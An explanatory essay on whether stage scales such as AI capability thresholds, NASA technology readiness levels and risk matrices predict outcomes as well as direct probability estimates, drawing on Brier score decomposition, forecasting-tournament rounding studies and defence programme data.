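# Stage Scales and Direct Probability Estimates in Tracking AI Progress

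## Two ways to judge how close a milestone is

People who track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) either name the level a system has reached or estimate the probability that a particular event will happen by a certain date.

Both kinds of description exist for Gemini 4 Argon, a Google DeepMind model. The company has set "Critical Capability Levels" (CCLs), abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. Two of these levels cover automating and accelerating machine-learning research, and Argon's model card lists both as "CCL not reached". FutureSearch, a forecasting company, looked at Google DeepMind's position in October 2026 and estimated a roughly 31% chance that a crossing would be reported before the end of 2027.

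The level describes Argon at release, while the percentage is the chance of a later event, which depends on models that Google DeepMind has yet to build and on whether the company would report a crossing if it found one. Someone who knows only that Argon has not reached the level could believe in a 3% chance or a 90% chance without contradicting the model card. Yet people often use levels to predict the future. They assume that a project at a late stage must be nearly done, or that a model below the threshold must be safe for now. The question is whether they make more systematic errors than people who state a probability outright.

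### The terms

A *milestone* is a defined event in AI development that either has happened or has not. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses one called Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

A *stage scale* is an ordered list of levels, with no fixed distance between them, that describes how far a system or project has come. Space agencies use a scale of nine technology readiness levels, and the capability thresholds of AI companies form shorter scales.

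A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for the quantity one cares about. The group's original proxy for Automated Coder was the "time horizon", the length of coding task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. The evaluation organisation METR measures this horizon, but Lifland and colleagues concede that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead report that Kokotajlo cut his median for the required horizon from three years to one because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That revision was his own judgment about what the milestone requires. By August the group had two more candidate proxies, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their engineers. Each needs a similar judgment about what value would show that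 the milestone has been reached.

A *direct probability estimate* is a stated percentage chance that a defined event happens by a defined date. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives a chance of 60% or more that AI research and development with no human involvement happens by the end of 2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a bit below 30% for full automation of AI research and development by the same date, up from around 15% shortly before, and warns that these guesses are unstable. The two definitions may differ slightly, but probably not by enough to explain the twofold gap between the estimates.

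The *Brier score* is the usual way to grade such estimates. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Taking Clark's estimate as 0.6 and Redwood's as 0.3, Clark scores 0.16 and Redwood 0.49 if the event happens by the end of 2028. If it does not, Clark scores 0.36 and Redwood 0.09. Either result would be weak evidence about who forecasts better, and grading a forecaster takes many forecasts, because an event can happen even when its true chance is only 30%.

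Given many forecasts, we can measure two separate qualities. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. *Resolution* is how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes. Yates's *External Correspondence* (1982) gives a deliberately absurd example of resolution without calibration. An analyst gives only even tenths (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on) on days when the stock market goes on to rise, and only odd tenths on all other days. These forecasts separate the two kinds of day perfectly, even though the numbers are useless at face value.

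The last term, the *base rate*, is how often an event has followed in past cases of the same kind. It connects a stage to a probability.

### What people infer from a stage

People use a stage to infer how mature a technology is, how long the next step will take and how likely harm is. Each inference needs evidence beyond the stage itself, and some need much more than others.

Judging maturity requires the fewest assumptions. OpenAI stated in the GPT-5.6 system card that none of that release's three models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In November 2026 it determined that the larger of its two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra, meets that threshold and the smaller, GPT-6.2 Sol, does not (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A reader can conclude that Astra is better at AI research than the GPT-5.6 models were by assuming only that OpenAI applied the same threshold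 in the same way both times.

Time is harder to judge, because the levels are not a fixed distance apart and the pace of progress can change. The AI Futures Project also tracks a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all of them expected it in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They changed their minds because METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate. The milestone had not arrived by either date, so a record of only whether it had arrived would have shown no change.

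Harm is the outcome least closely tied to a model's stage. Its probability depends on what the model can do, who gets access, how many of those people want to cause damage, and what obstacles they face. Those obstacles can change when a model moves up a level, because capability thresholds are meant to trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI reports that it applied its strongest safeguards so far to both GPT-6.2 models. A model at a higher level may therefore be more or less likely to cause harm than its predecessor. A company that wants to limit harm itself would need a *risk threshold*, which is a limit stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. A capability threshold is at best a proxy for that limit.

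### When a stage gives a good probability

Forecasting involves sorting cases into groups, which a stage scale does, and then giving each group a probability, which comes from the base rate. If 40% of past projects at some stage succeeded, the forecast for a new project at that stage is 40%.

The Brier score shows how good this forecast is. Suppose a forecaster says *p* for a group of cases in which the event really happens with frequency *q*. The expected score for that group is

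$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ is the price of a wrong number, and it vanishes when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting honestly. The term $q(1-q)$ remains however good the number is, because it reflects how mixed the group is. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) carries the algebra through for any number of groups. The result is

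$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration loss} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Let $w_k$ be the share of cases in group *k*, and *b* the frequency of the event over all cases. The calibration loss is $\sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2$, the average squared gap between forecast probability and observed frequency. The resolution is $\sum_k w_k (q_k - b)^2$, which grows as the groups' frequencies spread out around *b*, and the uncertainty is $b(1-b)$.

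Statisticians usually call the calibration loss "reliability", which is confusing because a high value is bad. The other two terms measure forecasting skill, while uncertainty depends only on the cases and is the same for every forecaster.

Now let the groups be stages and the numbers be their base rates. If the base rates are known and stable, every $p_k$ equals $q_k$ and the calibration loss is zero. The forecast is calibrated, but coarse. Cases at the same stage can have very different chances, and the stage forecast treats them alike. The law of total variance gives the cost:

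$$\text{variance of true chances} = \text{variance between stages} + \text{average variance within stages}.$$

A stage forecaster gets resolution equal to the variance between stages, and a better-informed forecaster could add the variance within them. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, treat the same problem in weather forecasting, where agencies often simplify fine-grained probabilities into a few categories before publishing them. They compare this to passing the forecasts through a staircase function, and they derive the terms that measure the resulting loss of accuracy.

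Coarseness makes a forecast less useful but doesn't bias it. A stage systematically misleads people only if they attach the wrong number to it.

There may be no base rate to use. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally at the High level for self-improvement, so there is no record of what follows such a release. Anyone who turns that level into a probability has to rely on judgment, and so is making a direct estimate, perhaps without noticing.

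The event's frequency may also have shifted. Yates shows that a forecaster who always states the same probability *c*, when the event's real frequency is *d*, scores $d(1-d) + (c-d)^2$. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which introduced the score, gives an example with ten occasions on which it rained three times. A constant forecast of 30% scores 0.21, and a constant forecast of 20%, from a climate record that did not fit the period, scores 0.22. (Brier's own figures are twice as large because the original score also counts the forecast of no rain.) The penalty is small because the record was only ten percentage points off, but it grows with the square of the error, so a record thirty points off would add nine times as much to the score.

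Finally, the people who assign the stage may be biased. For example, a project team might move itself up a level early to keep its funding. If teams have always done this to the same degree, it barely affects the forecast, because the base rate for the level already includes projects that moved up early. The forecast goes wrong when teams change this habit, or when the base rate comes from independent reviewers but the team rates its own current stage. AI companies may have the opposite incentive, since a higher level obliges them to add safeguards.

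### One hundred projects at one stage

To compare a stage forecast with an expert's, suppose 100 projects are all at the same stage. Half are weak, with a 10% chance of success, and half are strong, with a 70% chance. On average, 5 of the weak projects and 35 of the strong ones succeed, so the base rate for the stage is 40%.

A forecaster who knows only the stage gives every project a 40% chance. The squared error is 0.36 for each of the 40 successes and 0.16 for each of the 60 failures, for an average of 0.24. A forecaster who knows each project's true chance, either 10% or 70%, averages 0.15. The difference of 0.09 is the resolution that the stage average lacks.

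A third forecaster is an expert who always tells weak projects from strong ones but is too confident of success, giving the weak ones a 50% chance and the strong ones 95%. Each weak project gets a penalty of 0.25 whether it succeeds or fails. Among the strong projects, the penalty is almost zero for each of the 35 successes and 0.90 for each of the 15 failures. The average penalty is 0.26, which is worse than the average for the forecaster who could not tell the projects apart.

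| Forecaster | Weak projects | Strong projects | Calibration loss | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows each true chance | 10% | 70% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Overconfident expert, lowered by 32.5 points | 17.5% | 62.5% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Stage average | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Says 50% to everything | 50% | 50% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Overconfident expert | 50% | 95% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
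| Outdated stage average | 60% | 60% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.28 |

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* offers a way to read these figures as differences between scores. The expert's calibration loss is 0.11, which is the score of the forecasts as issued (0.26) minus their score after recalibration (0.15). The expert's resolution is 0.09, which is the score of the base-rate forecast (0.24) minus that same recalibrated score. Under the rule in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a forecast is worth having only if its resolution is larger than its calibration loss, so the expert's forecasts fail.

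Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistician can in principle always correct poor calibration afterwards, but that no such correction adds resolution. Nearly all of this expert's loss comes from optimism, because the average forecast is 72.5% while the average chance is 40%. Subtracting 32.5 points from every forecast lowers the score to 0.16, whereas no adjustment of a single stage average can lower it below 0.24. Knowing how much to subtract requires a record of past forecasts with known outcomes, which is hard to build for AI milestones that happen once.

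The expert who says 50% to everything is in the table because people do this. Yates found that forecasters tended to say 50% when they felt they knew little about an event. How much they believed they knew had very little to do with how accurate they were.

The outdated stage average comes from older projects, of which only a sixth were weak and 60% succeeded. Using that average now is worse than relying on the overconfident expert. In this example, the two perform equally well when the base rate is off by about 15 points.

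Scores like these are comparable only over the same cases, because some cases are easier to predict than others. Yates describes two diagnosticians, one scoring 0.13 on patients of whom 10% have a disease, the other 0.23 on patients of whom 45% have it. Lower scores are better, but only the second diagnostician beat the base rate. Saying 10% for every patient in the first group would have scored 0.09, which is better than 0.13. Saying 45% for every patient in the second group would have scored about 0.25, which is worse than 0.23.

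Direct judgment therefore beats a stage forecast when it gains more in resolution than it loses in calibration. If the stage has a sound base rate, the stage forecast is well calibrated, so the expert's extra resolution must outweigh any miscalibration in the expert's estimates. If the base rate is missing or out of date, the stage forecast is miscalibrated too, and even a badly calibrated expert may do better.

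## What is lost when probabilities are rounded into levels

Researchers can isolate the loss from rounding by taking forecasts people made as percentages, rounding them into a few levels, and scoring both versions. The judgments are the same, so any change in the score comes from the rounding.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) did this with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. A total of 1,832 people made the forecasts between 2011 and 2015, on 380 yes-or-no questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date.

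The study tested how intelligence agencies express probabilities, which is mostly in words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

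### Rounding the tournament forecasts

Friedman and colleagues tried four sets of levels that match how agencies express uncertainty. Phrases like "we judge" give two levels, since they show only whether a claim is probably true. Low, moderate and high confidence make three levels. The National Intelligence Council had a scale of seven equal levels, from "remote" to "almost certain". The Director of National Intelligence's 2015 scale also has seven, but the end levels are about five percentage points wide and the "likely" and "unlikely" levels are much wider.

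The researchers then moved every forecast to the midpoint of its level. With three levels, for example, forecasts of 70% and 98% both become 83.3%. The table shows how much this worsened the Brier score on the median question.

| Forecasters | Median Brier score before rounding | Seven unequal levels | Seven equal levels | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.162 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
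| All forecasters | 0.121 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Trained groups | 0.100 | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.032 | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost the most under every scheme. Their mean losses, 236% for three levels and 562% for two, are misleading because a few questions can dominate an average of percentage changes. For example, if a superforecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding to two levels turns the 2% into 25% and the score into 0.0625, which is about 156 times as large.

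Even so, rounding to two levels hurts good forecasters more than poor ones. Applied to the median scores in the table, the losses are roughly 0.045 for superforecasters and 0.016 for untrained individuals. Mellers, one of the study's authors, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision can be legitimate, but that coarse scales discard the beliefs of the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters.

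The number of levels matters so much because the Brier penalty for a wrong number is a square, here $(p-m)^2$ for a calibrated forecaster who believes *p* and reports the midpoint *m*. With *k* equal levels, *m* is never more than $1/(2k)$ away from *p*, so the expected cost is at most

$$\frac{1}{4k^2}.$$

When probabilities are rounded to the midpoints of equal-width levels, the maximum squared rounding error is 0.063 for two levels, 0.028 for three and 0.005 for seven. If the forecasts are spread evenly within each level, the average squared error is a third of the maximum.

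Forecasts in the tournament were spread unevenly, with about 19% at exactly 0% or 100%, so the placement of the levels matters as well as their number. Rounding superforecasters' estimates into seven equal levels worsened their scores by 10.2% at the median, compared with 1.7% for seven levels that were narrower at the ends.

### Where on the scale the loss is largest

Superforecasters lost the most accuracy at the two ends of the scale. With seven equal levels, rounding forecasts below 14% or above 86% made their scores 32% worse at the median and 86% worse on average. Rounding forecasts in the middle level, around 50%, made scores 1% to 2% worse. Superforecasters could evidently tell a 2% chance from a 10% chance, but rounding gave both the same value.

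Across all forecasters, rounding made the extreme forecasts 3.4% worse on average but 0.5% better at the median. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the median improvement was 7.5%. Many of these forecasts were too extreme, and moving a 0% up to 7% corrected some of the excess. The largest median loss for all forecasters, 3.7%, was in the levels next to the extremes, at roughly 15–28% and 72–85%.

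The researchers also looked for the smallest number of equal levels that caused no detectable loss. That number averaged 6.1 across questions, and 11.3 for individual superforecasters. Their simplest regression implies between three and four levels for a man of average age and accuracy who was not a superforecaster. These numbers partly reflect how much data each person supplied, because a longer record makes smaller losses detectable. An hour of randomly assigned training raised the number by about two thirds of a level. Numeracy and education made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for accuracy.

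The study's design has some limits. It did not randomly assign forecasters to use words or numbers, so it measures what rounding does to numerical forecasts, and people who think in words from the start might do better or worse. Rounding to the midpoint could also reduce accuracy because the midpoint is the wrong number for the level, not just because the levels are coarse, although the results held when the researchers used the average forecast in each level instead. Forecasters made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, a much shorter horizon than most questions about AI milestones have.

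### Grids of likelihood and severity

The Brier score also barely penalizes large relative errors in the probabilities of rare disasters. Giving a 1% chance to an event whose true chance is 0.1% adds only 0.00008 to the expected score. But if the event would kill thousands of people, the forecaster has overstated the expected deaths tenfold.

Organisations often handle such hazards with a *risk matrix*, a grid of likelihood levels against severity levels in which each cell has a colour or a priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that these grids can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one, and that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

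The likelihood levels in the Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF CRR Matrix* (2025), a grid that English emergency planners use, can help show how rounding can reverse a ranking. "Medium" covers chances of 1–5% and "high" covers 5–25%. Suppose that for hazards causing 100 to 1,000 deaths, a single severity level, the grid is amber at medium likelihood and red at high. The severity level, the colours and the two hazards below are invented.

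| Hazard | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Rating | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical leak | 6% (high) | 110 | Red | 6.6 |
| Dam failure | 4% (medium) | 900 | Amber | 36 |

The chemical leak gets the higher priority, although the dam failure has more than five times as many expected deaths. The leak is barely inside the higher likelihood level, while the dam failure is near the top of the severity level they share.

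This can happen wherever two cells with different ratings share an edge. If the likelihood at that edge is *t* and the severity level runs from *a* to *b*, a hazard in the lower-rated cell can have an expected loss of almost $t \times b$, while one in the higher-rated cell can have an expected loss barely above $t \times a$. Since *b* is larger than *a*, the ratings must put some pairs of hazards in the wrong order. Here *a* is 5 deaths and *b* is 50, so an amber hazard could have almost ten times the expected loss of a red one.

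A reversal also requires one hazard to be more likely and the other more severe. If one hazard is both, a sensibly coloured grid never rates it lower. Reversals are therefore most common when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare.

In the extreme case, a grid ranks risks less accurately than a coin toss. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's counterexample, in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. In this example, the constant is 0.75 and a two-by-two grid separates low from high at 0.5 on both axes. A hazard with severity 0.1 has frequency 0.65, so the grid rates it medium, and its risk is 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065. A hazard with severity 0.375 also has frequency 0.375, so the grid rates it low, but its risk is 0.375 × 0.375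 ≈ 0.14. With these numbers, every hazard in the low cell has a higher risk than every hazard in the medium cells.

Open-ended levels cause a similar problem. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example of Cox's that uses a US military grid. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency level, so only the size of each spill separates them, and the ten-pound leak gets the higher rating. The one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other.

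*The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) argues that risk depends not only on likelihood and outcome but also on how much the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome. So the military grid might be right about the fuel if one large spill does more harm than hundreds of tiny ones. But this argument doesn't justify the grid's rating of the chemical leak, because an official who especially dreads mass deaths would want the dam failure ranked even further above it.

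Better colouring solves part of the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's minimum requirement that every red hazard should be worse than every green one. Red and green cells then cannot share an edge, so the grid needs at least one colour between them. With two further consistency conditions, only one colouring of a three-by-three grid remains: green along the left column and the bottom row, red in the top right corner, and yellow elsewhere. Under this colouring, yellow hazards can still be worse than red ones, and every hazard in the lowest likelihood level is green, however catastrophic it would be.

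According to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, most of the papers in one review coloured their risk grids inconsistently, with some red cells representing less risk than some yellow ones.

It is less clear how often reversals matter in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a grid on infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, so this should have been a hard case. The grid grouped together risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but it did not put any of the real infections in the wrong order, and the researchers had to invent hazards to produce a reversal.

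The test slightly favored the grid because each infection's severity score came from its severity level, so there was no variation within a level to cause mistakes. It also helped that each level was about ten times the one before, which suits hazards whose frequencies range from less than one in a million to nearly one.

### The case for levels

The obvious advantage of risk matrices is speed. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard that describes them as relatively easy to use and quick to produce a ranking. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, adds that a grid keeps a workshop on track and that the resulting discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating.

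People may also find it easier to agree on a level than on a percentage, but they can agree on a level and still mean different things by it. Kennedy and his generals used the same phrase and drew opposite conclusions from it. According to the same international standard, ratings are very subjective and tend to vary significantly between raters. Numerical boundaries make the wording clearer but don't determine the probability.

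A stronger argument for levels is that they can trigger actions. Suppose an official will evacuate a town if the chance of a flood exceeds 20%. The official only needs to know whether the town is at a level that starts at 20%, because a 25% chance and a 90% chance lead to the same order. The lost detail matters when two towns are at that level and the official has only enough buses for one, or when someone with a different cut-off relies on the same warning.

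Forecasters can avoid much of this loss by keeping the probabilities used to set the level. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a system that generates warning levels from probability forecasts of how severe the hazard or its impact will be. The UK's national risk assessment attaches percentages to its likelihood levels. The top level starts at only 25% because, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, all the risks in the assessment are relatively unlikely. Most of the levels therefore cover the low probabilities where the forecasts fall, but each can still be wide. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives future pandemics a likelihood of 5–25%, so the expected harm could differ fivefold within that level.

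Rounding poor forecasts loses little accuracy and can even improve it. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman analysed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). Those 90% judgments have an expected Brier score of 0.33. Rounding them to the midpoint of the top level would improve the score to 0.29 with three equal levels (83.3%) and to 0.26 with two (75%).

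But seven equal levels would raise the same judgments to 92.9% and worsen the score to 0.35. Rounding helps only if it moves the forecast in the right direction. Training the forecasters is a better remedy, and in Friedman's study two minutes of training significantly improved performance.

### Is the loss large enough to condemn stage scales?

Rounding probabilities into levels loses little accuracy by itself. Using seven well-placed levels worsens scores by less than 2% at the median, even for superforecasters. Seven equal levels worsen a calibrated forecaster's expected score by at most 0.005, while a base rate that is wrong by 15 percentage points worsens it by 0.0225. Better evidence about what each level implies therefore usually helps more than adding levels.

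A scale with only two or three levels is harder to defend if good forecasts are available. An AI company's capability threshold has just two levels, reached and not reached, though these may be enough for deciding when to trigger a safeguard.

The tournament result also omits much of the loss a stage scale can cause. Friedman and colleagues sorted forecasts by probability, so cases in the same level always had similar forecasts. A stage scale sorts cases by something else, such as technical maturity, so one level can contain cases with very different probabilities. In the earlier example of one hundred projects, the resulting loss was 0.09, more than fifteen times the largest loss that seven equal levels could cause for a calibrated forecaster.

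## Technology readiness levels in space and defence programmes

A readiness level records what engineers have already demonstrated. Several teams have compared the levels of space and defence programmes with their schedules and budgets to check whether the levels also predict delay and cost.

NASA developed the scale in the 1970s, partly because its researchers and mission planners disagreed about what proved that a technology was ready. According to *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015), the first published version appeared in 1989 with seven levels, and the present nine-level version dates from 1995.

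| Level | What engineers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles |
| 2 | A concept or an application, on paper |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function, by analysis and experiment |
| 4 | Components that work in a laboratory |
| 5 | Components that work in a relevant environment, such as a realistic simulation |
| 6 | A prototype or model that works in a relevant environment |
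| 7 | A prototype that works in the operational environment, such as space |
| 8 | A finished system that has passed its qualification tests |
| 9 | A system that has worked on real missions |

In 1999 the US Congress's audit agency, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), urged the Defense Department to adopt the scale. It also recommended bringing technologies to at least level 7 before engineering and manufacturing development, the phase that turns a technology into a weapon ready for production. In 2001 the department began requiring new procurement programmes to use the scale, but it asks only for level 6 at Milestone B, the review that opens this phase.

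GAO had evidence for the stricter rule from a 2007 comparison of 62 defence programmes. Programmes at level 7 or above when system development began finished practically on time and on budget, while the others averaged 32% growth in development cost and a 20-month delay.

### Does the level predict delay?

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, looked for a similar pattern in 28 NASA programmes. They measured slippage relative to the original schedule:

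$$\text{slippage} = \frac{\text{final duration} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{initial estimate}} \times 100\%.$$

Each programme's starting level was the average level of its components, weighted by cost and rounded down, so 4.62 became 4.

| Level at start | Average slippage | Worst case on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 209% |
| 5 | 57% | 118% |
| 6 | 20% | 67% |
| 7 | 19% | 38% |
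| 8 | 7% | 21% |

The curve fitted to the averages falls by about 43% with each additional level. But at every level, at least one programme finished almost on schedule. A programme that started at level 4 might therefore take as long as planned or about three times as long.

The curve for the averages has an R² of 0.94, which means that it accounts for 94% of the variation among the five averages. This figure doesn't cover all the variation among the 28 programmes, because averaging removes the differences between programmes at the same level. Those differences make it hard to forecast a single programme.

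Conrow (2011), in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, re-examined several of the team's assertions. El-Khoury and Kenley (2014), in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, report that his own regression on the NASA data gave an R² of only 0.26. When he repeated the team's calculations with a correction for the small sample, he got 0.52 and 0.02. An R² of 0.26 would mean that differences between levels account for roughly a quarter of the variance, so a forecaster who knew only a programme's level could not predict most of the variation between programmes.

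The level was still useful for correcting the planners' own schedule estimates, which were too short on average at every level. A manager who knew how far past estimates at level 4 had fallen short, for example, could have added 78% to the schedule.

Dubos and colleagues also used readiness levels to estimate the probability of schedule overruns. For a programme starting at level 6, they calculated that adding 30% to the schedule leaves a 50% chance of overrunning the extended schedule. Adding 43% leaves a 20% chance, and adding 56% leaves a 5% chance.

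These percentages are probably too optimistic. The team had too little data to find the shape of the distribution, so they assumed a bell curve and estimated its standard deviation as a quarter of the range. With about six programmes per level, the range of bell-shaped data averages only about 2.5 standard deviations. Dividing the range by 2.5 instead of 4 would raise the margin for a 20% risk from 43% to about 51%.

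The general method does not depend on the bell curve. *Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons* (Metcalf, Schendt and Vera, 2022) combines historical level data with Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a schedule many times with randomly drawn durations.

### Why the studies disagree about cost

*The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and colleagues, 2015) distinguished two kinds of maturity in a sample of 37 weapon systems. Technology maturity was the readiness level of the critical technologies, and design maturity was the percentage of design drawings ready for release. Systems with mature designs had less cost growth and less delay. Systems with mature technology also had less delay, but technology maturity had no detectable relationship with cost.

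This conflicts with GAO's 32% difference in development cost. One possible reason is that programmes with immature technologies also tend to have unfinished designs, in which case GAO's figure would reflect the cost of both rather than of immature technology alone.

In *System Maturity Estimation During Program Execution*, Kamp and Malalla (2019) predicted a programme's level from its delay, rather than the reverse. They used 151 observations of 48 major weapon programmes from 2007 to 2017. Programmes rarely publish their levels, so Kamp and Malalla inferred them from the tests each programme had reached. They then fitted an ordinal regression, a method for outcomes that have an order but no fixed spacing.

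Longer schedule delays were associated with lower technology readiness levels. Each unit of relative schedule change, apparently a 100% overrun, multiplied the odds of being at or below a given level by 8.97. The 95% confidence interval is 2.4 to 33.6, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. For a 25% overrun, the central estimate implies that the odds are multiplied by about 1.7.

The model predicted the exact level 56% of the time and came within one level 85% of the time, compared with 36% and 70% for always guessing level 8. Kamp and Malalla reasonably conclude that managers can treat a slipping schedule as a sign of immaturity, but a manager who wants the chance of delay at level 6 needs the reverse calculation, from level to delay.

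In *Exploring Performance in Science and Technology Programs*, Ritschel, Drylie and colleagues (2021) studied 43 projects from US Air Force research laboratories. Projects whose last known readiness level was 6 or higher were less likely to run late, but those at level 6 or 7 were more likely to have cost growth above the sample's average of 68%.

The cost result is weak because only five projects were at level 6 or 7. Ritschel and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if level and cost growth were unrelated. They required every expected count to be at least five and discarded seven other results that broke this rule. The cost result also breaks it, because the five projects are divided between high and low cost growth, and the two expected counts add up to only five.

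They also ran 77 tests of whether technology readiness levels were related to outcomes. Five were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about four.

| Study | Sample | When the level applies | Higher level and delay | Higher level and cost growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubos and colleagues | 28 NASA programmes | Start of programme | Less delay | Not studied |
| GAO (2007) | 62 defence programmes | Start of system development | Less delay | Less growth |
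| Katz and colleagues | 37 weapon systems | Milestone B | Less delay | No relationship found |
| Kamp and Malalla | 48 weapon programmes | During development | Less delay | Not studied |
| Ritschel and colleagues | 43 laboratory projects | Last known level (delay) | Less delay | More growth, from five projects |

The results for delay point in the same direction in all five studies, but the results for cost differ, partly because the samples contain projects of different sizes. The median contract in the laboratory study was worth $1 million, while a major weapon programme spends more than $300 million on research and development or more than $1.8 billion on procurement, in 1990 dollars.

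Cost growth also means different things in laboratories and in production programmes. Ritschel and colleagues suggest that a laboratory may invest more in a technology because it is maturing well. An overrun on a production aircraft is harder to interpret as a sign of progress.

The measured effect also depends on which levels a study covers. In the NASA data, average slippage differs by 71 percentage points between levels 4 and 8 but by only one point between levels 6 and 7. A study of programmes that had all passed a level 6 review could find almost no effect, even if slippage differed widely across the full scale.

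A technology can be on time and on budget and still fail. Fahimian and Behdinan (2017), in *On Characterization of Technology Readiness Level Coefficients for Design*, describe a satellite solar array that GAO had listed at level 6 at launch, with no cost growth or delay. Arrays of this design later lost power in orbit, and insurance claims for six spacecraft came to $1.04 billion.

### How far apart are the levels?

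A programme at level 6 has completed five of the eight steps from level 1 to level 9. Describing it as about 60% finished assumes that the steps are equal.

El-Khoury and Kenley examined how long each step took for 19 aeronautical technologies at NASA. The median times were similar across steps, at one year for each of the first five and between 1 and 1.4 years for the last three, but individual technologies varied widely. Going from level 5 to level 6 took about five weeks for one technology and 22 years for the tiltrotor, which lets an aircraft take off like a helicopter and fly like an aeroplane.

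This one case also affects the evidence for GAO's threshold. El-Khoury and Kenley found that the standard deviation of the time remaining until level 9 was more than 10 years at each level up to 5 but 5.6 years at level 6, and they took this sharp fall as support for GAO's advice. Without the tiltrotor, the standard deviation is about 4.6 years at level 5 and 4.4 at level 6, so the sharp fall disappears. Forecasters should allow for very long delays, but a single one cannot show at which level the risk drops.

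The data are also limited because NASA staff reconstructed the dates from memory and the sample contains only technologies that reached level 6 or 9. The sample therefore provides some evidence about how long success takes, but none about the chance of failure.

Technologies that moved quickly through the first steps tended to keep doing so until level 5, but their early pace was only weakly related to how long they took after level 6. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that this is because the technology passes from a research laboratory to a team building an operational system. Their best forecasting method, which used a technology's own earlier steps, reduced the median forecast error by 15% compared with giving every technology the same estimate.

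The steps between levels differ considerably in cost. Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data*, used archived costs from recent NASA missions and from instruments on the Mars Science Laboratory, and matched project reviews to approximate levels. The resulting cost curve was S-shaped, with the largest steps between levels 6 and 8. A project at level 6 may therefore be about to enter its most expensive period.

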